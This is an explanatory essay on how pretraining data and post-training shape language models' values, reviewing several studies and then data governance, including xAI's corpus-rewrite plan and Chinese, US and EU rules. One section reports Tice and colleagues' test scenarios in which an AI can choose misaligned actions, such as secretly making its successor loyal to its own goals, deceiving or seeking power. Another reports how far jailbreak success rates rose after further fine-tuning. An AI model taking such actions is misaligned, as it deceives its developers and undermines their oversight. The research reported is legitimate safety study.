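Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers with opposite opinions for 9,453 prompts to test whether the data or the methods were responsible. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the model had started with a low probability of opposing it. The method with a separate reward model left support almost unchanged in both cases. The researchers attribute this to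 the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities, and reducing the penalty's weight, *β*, did allow larger shifts.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change an assistant's opinions, but it doesn't show that the pretraining corpus no longer matters. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study. Models from both families became more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, but the study doesn't measure how much of the initial difference between the families remained.

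Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when post-training pushes in only one direction. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, covering six dimensions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which were not covered in training. This happened even when the original model had leaned the other way.

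The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. For example, after enough training towards individualism, a model chose the individualist answer even when a user asked it to put the group first. In most of these failures, the model also could not identify which answer matched the requested view. This effect is stronger than the reward formula implies, since under the formula a strong enough instruction could still bring out the views in the base model.

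The ability came back easily, however, when Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the most affected Llama models to recognize which answer belonged to which view. Both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the models largely kept their trained default. The fast recovery suggests that the models still contained the other view, though the similarity between the recognition prompts and the test prompts may explain part of the recovery. The experiment also used a single, one-sided aim, whereas companies combine many aims in post-training. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that their results describe models in public use.

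Researchers can also look for changes inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a theory from psychology that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The paper measured how well the internal activity of each of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions separated Reddit posts about each concern from other posts. All seven base models already made all five distinctions before post-training.

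Post-training then changed the models' representations of moral concerns in different ways. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and made all five concerns less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues describe this as selective rewiring. But their method measures how distinct the concerns are within a model, not how the model prioritizes them. A model could keep a clear concept of loyalty throughout post-training and still learn to give loyalty less weight in its answers.

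### When pretraining shows through

The formula suggests that pretraining matters most where post-training gives little guidance, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues fits this. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model learns and then draws on when asked to play a given part, such as an AI assistant. This prior corresponds to *q* for prompts that address the model as an AI.

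The researchers tested four base models on 4,174 scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current system's goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers generated documents to match the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

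| Pretraining corpus | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of positive documents carried over to new scenarios, but the harm from negative ones did not. Adding positive documents also worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the positive documents describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text contains hardly any such situations.

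They then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The odds of a misaligned choice differed between these two models by a factor of about eight before post-training and five after it. The tests before and after post-training used different instructions, so this comparison is rough, but most of the difference seems to have remained.

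A fairly simple explanation is that post-training gave the models little direct guidance on the choices in the test. Its safety examples mostly taught them to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the scenarios tested for deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and the omission of several methods now common at leading companies, including training on written principles. They had the resources for only one pretraining run per condition. A developer who trained directly against deception might well close the gap.

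The corpus can also influence the rewards, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favored words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

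On average, reward models based on Gemma and Llama both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way as the reward models' scores.

To see whether preference training would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also kept a clear gap, but their training method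 was designed to preserve the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the corpus, because Llama and Gemma also differ in size, vocabulary and other design choices, and Christian and colleagues started from versions that had already been through instruction tuning. Still, the result casts doubt on treating rewards as independent of pretraining. If a forum-heavy corpus led a reward model to favour answer A by 0.5, alignment training with a *β* of 1 would strengthen the effect of the sources, raising the probability of A from 65 to 76 percent.

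Pretraining can also influence how a model responds to fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as judging an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is. On one measure of this bias, which runs from −1 to 1, the base models OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After each model's usual fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

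The two models had learned from different instructions, so Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on both instruction datasets, running each combination three times with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instructions. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two common datasets.

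Here too, "pretraining" covers every difference between base models, including architecture. The results also concern habits of reasoning, which instruction data presumably seldom addresses, so they don't show that a model would keep its political opinions through fine-tuning that targets them. But they do show that testing a base model can miss something, since a score near zero before fine-tuning did not mean that the two models would behave alike afterwards.

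One proposed reason for this persistence is the amount of pretraining text. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and others on "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to behaviour it learned in pretraining when it is trained further. That work also suggests that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. On this view, a value that developers add late and with little text should be easy to lose.

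In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 generated documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point, since its list of contributions describes the gains as surviving conventional fine-tuning.

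Their documents contained about 5 million tokens. In one of Tice and colleagues' experiments, the positive documents contained 500 million tokens, about a hundred times as many, but appeared only in a short extra stage at the end of base training. The effect lasted through post-training and was only two percentage points smaller than when the documents appeared throughout base training. The studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that quantity explains the contrast, but the comparison suggests that quantity matters more than whether developers call the stage "pretraining".

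### When the two stages interact

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the assistant's values from the beginning of training. They wrote a constitution, a document of moral guidelines, and had a language model write short first-person comments applying it to web pages. They inserted these comments into about 10 percent of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. A special marker before each comment distinguished the assistant's voice from the page's text.

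They trained several models with 3 billion parameters. One had the comments in its training data throughout pretraining, another only during midtraining, and a third not at all. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed the constitution's values. In moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the model with comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model without them. Adding the comments only in midtraining did not improve results on these dilemmas.

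The benefit from early comments depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the same prompts with ordinary answers that didn't express the constitution's values, and the extra improvement on the dilemmas did not appear. They conclude that post-training has to connect the assistant to the values learned earlier, a process they call persona binding. A developer who judged the pretraining corpus by the finished assistant could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the fine-tuning data.

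They also tested whether the assistant used anything it had learned only in pretraining. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts to which that article applied. The model with comments from the start still cited the missing article, at 21 percent of the usual rate on average across five articles. The model without pretraining comments never did, because its training had never included the article.

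Which stage matters more depended on what was tested, even in the same models. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from zero to 60 percent. This had little effect on the models' answers to the moral dilemmas or on how well they followed the constitution, and the models with early comments stayed ahead throughout. But even a small share sharply reduced the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, because fine-tuning directly taught the models to refuse such requests.

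The refusals were also easier to undo. Further training on chemistry texts raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. The models also became worse at the dilemmas and at following the constitution, but those with early comments stayed ahead. Mixing in a few thousand of the original safety examples reversed most of the damage.

Minder and colleagues found that early training was essential for values, while Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late worked almost as well. This may be because Tice and colleagues' late documents described choices much like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the models to apply general principles to unfamiliar situations. Scale may also matter, since the advantage of early over late comments on the dilemmas fell from 19 points to 4 when Minder and colleagues used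 a smaller model and a fifth of the text. Both studies used only one training run per condition, so neither can rule out chance differences between runs.

Pretraining on worse text can even produce a better assistant. Among Tice and colleagues' base models, the one trained with added documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action most often, but after post-training it did so less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text. They suggest an explanation from work by Li and others, who found that adding text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to a pretraining corpus made toxicity easier to remove afterwards. Post-training may be able to target bad behaviour more precisely when the model has a clear internal representation of it.

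The reward formula does not allow such a reversal. If two models have the same rewards and the same *β*, the one that starts with the higher probability of a bad answer must also end with the higher probability. So what a model learns in pretraining must also affect how post-training changes it. But the reversal doesn't always happen. When Tice and colleagues added the negative documents at other stages of training, misalignment remained higher after post-training under some conditions. A developer therefore can't assume that more toxic forum text in the corpus will make the assistant either more or less toxic after alignment training.

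### From text about AI to ordinary source weights

The best-controlled evidence that pretraining choices persist comes from text about how AI systems behave or from comments in the assistant's own voice. Court opinions and forum threads differ from both, because they seldom describe what an AI assistant ought to do, and an assistant usually has no reason to speak as a judge or an anonymous poster.

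One of Minder and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that this difference matters. When they rewrote the comments in the third person, the model followed the constitution hardly any better than one trained without comments. Tice and colleagues' documents had a large effect even though they were often news articles or stories about AI systems, so a text doesn't have to be in the first person. But it may need some connection to the assistant's role. If so, changing the weight of court opinions would affect an assistant's values less than adding the same amount of text about AI.

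Comparisons between model families show that an assistant or reward model can inherit something from its base model, but Llama and Gemma differ far more than two models trained on the same corpus with different source weights would. None of these studies changes the balance between forums and court opinions in the training data, applies the same modern post-training to both models and then compares the views they express. Until someone does this, estimates of how much a few percentage points matter depend on indirect evidence and on the formula.

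The formula suggests that the answer depends on how researchers ask the question. In the earlier rough calculation, ideal models supported a left-leaning policy 72 percent of the time when trained on The Pile and 64 percent when trained on Dolma 3. Suppose that both base models also give a balanced answer 20 percent of the time, and that alignment training rewards balanced answers by 3 more than answers favoring either side, with a *β* of 1.

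| Corpus | Support before tuning | Support after tuning | Balanced after tuning | Support after tuning, if the model must take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 58% | 12% | 83% | 72% |
| Dolma 3 | 51% | 11% | 83% | 64% |

In ordinary conversation, the two assistants would seem almost identical, because both would usually give a balanced answer. A questionnaire that didn't allow balanced answers would still show the original eight-point gap. This may partly explain why studies disagree. Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues made their models choose between options, which can reveal differences that rarely appear in conversation. Bhatia and colleagues let their models answer freely and counted neutrality as an answer, so a new tendency to stay neutral showed up as a large change in values.

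The calculation assumes that post-training favours neither side. If the people or models rating answers even slightly preferred one side, tuning could outweigh the difference between the corpora. The gap between 72 and 64 percent corresponds to a reward advantage of only about 0.37 when *β* is 1. A developer could therefore change an assistant's opinion on one policy far more easily with preference data than by reweighting a corpus of trillions of tokens.

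Preference data can override the choice of sources only for questions where raters reward the correct answer. Many people don't know whether a tenant in a particular place may withhold rent. Raters who don't know may choose the clearer or more confident answer, and a wrong answer with a friendly tone could score as well as a correct one. The rewards would then change how the assistant talks to the tenant, but its advice would still depend largely on the texts it had learned from.

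## Who should decide, and what should be made public?

The company that builds a language model nearly always chooses its source weights, quality filters and preference data. Ziems and colleagues point out that most users have little influence over how models are made, and that many people don't know their writing is in a corpus. A model can also affect people who never use it, such as the patients of a doctor who uses one to take clinical notes. Ziems and colleagues want developers to involve such people early, but they acknowledge that no formula determines whom to put first.

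### Volunteers as curators

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) compare design choices in technology to regulations in *BLOOM*. They argue that both shape people's lives, but that developers make their choices without the same consultation. The paper describes a language model built by BigScience, an open research workshop that tried to involve more people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started the project with French language researchers, and a French public grant covered the computing. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed directly.

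The participants worked under an ethical charter they had written together, which stressed inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. *Stronger Together* (2023) explains how the charter's values could shape the project's legal documents. For example, a commitment to reproducibility supports a licence that lets people reuse and study the model. The charter also had a section on its own legitimacy and limits, which left room for questioning its values. *BigScience* (2022) adds that 30 legal scholars spent a week examining the law on language models in different countries.

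The organizers began with eight of the world's largest languages and invited fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, they widened their coverage from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family of African languages, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could then add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the project processed them. Participants identified 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category, and also picked out websites of local importance.

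Participation changed the quality filter too. BigScience defined high-quality text as "written by humans for humans", whatever its content or grammar, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for their own languages. The filter was meant to remove spam and garbled text. Le Scao and colleagues wanted the people who selected the sources to choose the content because, unlike a classifier, they could be held accountable for it.

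The finished corpus held 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. About 30 percent was English, compared with 97.4 percent of The Pile. Choosing the languages gave the volunteers little control over how much text each one supplied. The 21 Niger-Congo languages together supplied about 0.4 gigabytes, less than 0.03 percent of the corpus. French supplied 13 percent and Hindi 1.5 percent, although Hindi has more speakers. Much of that gap presumably reflects how much text is available online in each language, and some may reflect who took part.

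The size of the training run also limited the volunteers' influence. Their sources did not contain enough text for the computing time available, so 38 percent of the corpus came from OSCAR, a multilingual collection extracted from Common Crawl. The project wanted a lasting international body to govern the data, but had not fully set one up before training began. It asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*. The charter also promised openness, but the project could redistribute only 223 of its 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians.

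### A developer's plan to rewrite its corpus

A company can act much faster when one person sets its direction. On 21 June 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, announced that its model Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result, according to LatestLY, which reproduced his post. He said that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much "garbage". The Decoder reported that he had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for training. Business Today (2025) described these as statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

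Correcting errors is an epistemic aim, and it is not unusual to use one model to rewrite another's training text. Olmo 3's developers did this with Reddit posts, but Musk's plan was broader. In the formula for an ideal model, a source weight determines how much each source counts, but rewriting changes the claims in the sources themselves. If Grok deleted a true statement from news reports, encyclopedias and forums alike, no choice of weights could restore it. The plan also used Grok to correct text that would later train Grok, so where Grok was wrong, it could delete the evidence of its error.

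Someone at the company would also have to decide what Grok should treat as an error. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it ignored sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorized, according to The Decoder. One employee could thus alter which sources a widely used model relied on, though in this case through its instructions rather than its training data.

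Grok did later write Grokipedia, and an experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues showed that further training on it can change a model's views. It is harder to establish whether xAI retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found that xAI, OpenAI and Google had published no proper summaries of their training data, though some companies had included a paragraph or two about data in other documents (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026).

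### Rules on content in China and the United States

China regulates the content of training data directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to use lawful sources and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, is more specific. Developers should assess each source before collecting it and reject the whole source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. Such content includes obscenity and text that subverts state power or damages national honour. Developers who use foreign text should combine it reasonably with domestic text, though the document gives no proportions.

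The 5 percent rule applies to whole sources, so it can remove much more than the text it targets. If 6 percent of the posts on a forum were forbidden, developers would also have to leave out the other 94 percent. A filter that scored documents separately would keep those posts.

In the United States, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) covers only what federal agencies buy. They may buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order sets no rule for the training data. It would presumably exclude a model whose developer gave forums more or less weight in the data to help a political party, but not one whose data favored that party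 by accident. This standard is close to the local neutrality that Phillips-Brown thinks is achievable.

The order lets vendors show compliance with documents such as a model's standing instructions, specifications and test results, and says agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where feasible. Under the Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance, agencies ask for an acceptable use policy and for model, system or data cards, which briefly describe how developers built and tested a system. A data card might mention the sources of training data, but the guidance does not prescribe a mixture of them.

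### The European summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of the data they used in every stage of training. It does not specify which views the data should contain. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include.

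| Subject | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Total amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, and a general description of the rest |
| Websites the developer crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or a shorter list for small companies |
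| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images or other media |
| Source weights | Nothing |

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is about twenty times as large as The Pile, but both would fall in the same size range. The threshold for naming a public dataset depends on the dataset's size, not its weight in the training mix. A developer who downloaded The Pile's sources separately would have to name the court opinions, which make up 6.2 percent of the total, but not Hacker News, which makes up 0.5 percent.

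The template also treats copies of Common Crawl as public datasets. A developer with a corpus like Olmo 3's, which is 76 percent Common Crawl, could therefore name the archive without listing the websites in it. Developers who use only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how they selected that part, which might reveal that they used a quality filter. But the section on removing illegal content expressly excludes selection meant to make a model more capable.

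The Commission hopes that summaries will help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data. A list of sources without their weights can't do this reliably. In the example of the tenant who asks about withholding rent, swapping the weights of forums and law made a plain yes roughly half as likely. Two developers could draw those two mixtures from the same pool of text and publish identical summaries.

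The Commission deliberately omitted weights to protect trade secrets, including exactly how developers curate their data. It required details only where people needed them to exercise their legal rights. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticizes the resulting requirements as inadequate even for copyright holders.

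Small teams can evidently comply. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five published summaries and passed four. The best was for Apertus, an open Swiss model, and the one that failed was for Microsoft's Phi. The large companies took little legal risk by staying silent at that point, because although the duty had applied since August 2025, enforcement could begin only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

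The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, but sources disagree on the exact date and on how many companies received the second of two sets. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives it as 24 August. According to Mondaq, the first set was about safety, and the second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about 20.

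The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. Even if companies complied fully, the mixtures would stay secret, because the office can enforce only what the template requires.

### Should developers publish their mixtures?

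Ceron and colleagues argue that governments should enforce transparency about data because it would help people monitor how models behave. In their own study, they could compare a model's political stances with its corpus only where both the model and the corpus were open, and only one of their three model families, Olmo 3, also had open post-training data. They worked from samples of hundreds of thousands of documents, so a published table of weights would not have been enough for them. Such a table would still let outsiders make rough estimates like the one for the tenant's question.

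Publication also makes criticism possible. Gao and colleagues explained why they excluded the US Congressional Record from The Pile, so anyone who disagrees can rebuild the dataset with it included. OpenAI published the weight it gave each source in GPT-3's training data, which lets outsiders work out how strongly the mix favoured pages linked from Reddit.

The trade secrets argument has some merit. DoReMi's mixture weights more than halved the training a model needed to reach the default model's accuracy, so a rival who copied good weights would save both trial runs and training time. But weights don't transfer well to a different corpus or, as Zhou and colleagues found, to a longer run. A rival without the same sources and training budget would therefore gain less from a published mixture, and rounding the published figures would reduce the gain further.

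Developers also fear lawsuits. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons notes that pretraining has already led to disputes in the United States, Britain and Germany, and Blankvoort and colleagues think that developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. But copyright holders have an obvious interest in finding out whether their work was used. Voluntary disclosure exposes the most candid developers to the most legal risk, which is a reason to either require it of everyone or expect it of no one. The risk comes mainly from naming sources, since a novelist who learns that books made up 8 percent of the training data still knows little about whether hers was included.

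Another objection to disclosure is that outsiders could manipulate the sources. Once OpenAI had revealed how heavily it weighted pages that Reddit users liked, a company that wanted favourable text in the next model knew where to post links and collect votes, and a government could use the same information to place propaganda. Percentages for broad categories such as "forums" would help manipulators much less than the names of individual websites, but the European template already requires some of those names. Developers could also wait until training ends to publish a mixture, although they often reuse sources in the next model.

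### Weights without the reasons for them

Suppose a developer publishes the share of its training data given to each topic, and text about crime and law gets 5.7 percent, as it did in experiments by Wettig and colleagues when the mixture was chosen to raise scores on the MMLU exam. That figure would not show that the developer cares about legal advice, because the optimizer would have produced the same figure for a developer who cared only about the exam. When the target also included the HellaSwag benchmark, the share fell to 3.8 percent. Someone who thinks law deserves a larger share therefore needs to know the target to know which choice to dispute.

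A published target doesn't always explain a weight. *Olmix* gave literature part of its share only because a cap on repetition limited more useful topics, so readers would need to know the cap too. A table of weights also doesn't show what the developers left out. The Congressional Record has no row in The Pile's table, and readers know it was excluded only because the compilers described the decision.

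A more useful disclosure would therefore include the tests the developers optimized for and how much each counted, the reference text or written criteria behind the quality filter, the limits on repetition, and the sources they considered and rejected. Most of this is short, and competitors would learn something from it about a company's priorities but little about how to reproduce its data. If outsiders also had the corpus or a sample of it, they could run small trials to check whether the stated target leads to roughly the published weights.

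The stated reasons might still be rationalizations, since a developer who wanted a certain mixture could look for tests that support it. Publishing the reasons would at least commit the company to a defence that others can examine. Unlike a bare table of weights, Musk's announcement included an aim, removing errors, but it gave no mixture and no standard for deciding what an error is. People of almost any political view could endorse that aim.

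### Developers, participants and governments

Developers can best judge how a data mixture will affect a model, because they can run the trials and correct mistakes quickly. Where several companies compete, or offer several models for different users, customers who dislike the choices behind one model can switch to another. This is a weak check when customers can't see those choices, and switching may change little, since Ceron and colleagues' comparison suggests that different English corpora contain similar stances. It also doesn't help people who are affected by someone else's use of a model.

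Participants bring knowledge that a company may lack. A fluent speaker can tell when a program has misidentified her language, which is why BigScience relied on fluent speakers. But anyone with the time could volunteer, so its participants were not a representative sample of the world's speakers. A developer could instead choose a panel at random. Its members would struggle to choose weights for 24 topics, but they could judge whether a wrong answer about an eviction is four times as bad as a dull conversation, and developers could build that judgment into the target. The developers would still decide which questions to ask the panel and how to translate its answers into tests.

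A government can set rules for every company at once, and in a democracy voters can remove it. It can also inspect data that companies won't publish. The AI Office can demand documents from developers and test their models, so a regulator could examine a training mixture without revealing it to competitors or to people who want to plant text in it. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgment without being able to see or dispute the reasons.

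Rules about content carry a particular risk because governments have a stake in how models describe them. Waight and colleagues found that datasets used to train language models already include text scripted or curated by the Chinese state, and a rule against text that damages national honour removes some of the writing that would contradict that text. The risk also applies to elected governments, since an administration that defines ideological bias for federal purchasing can expect its successor to define it differently. A rule that only requires disclosure gives officials less control over the views in a corpus, but it still lets the developer choose the weights, even if many people object once they are public.
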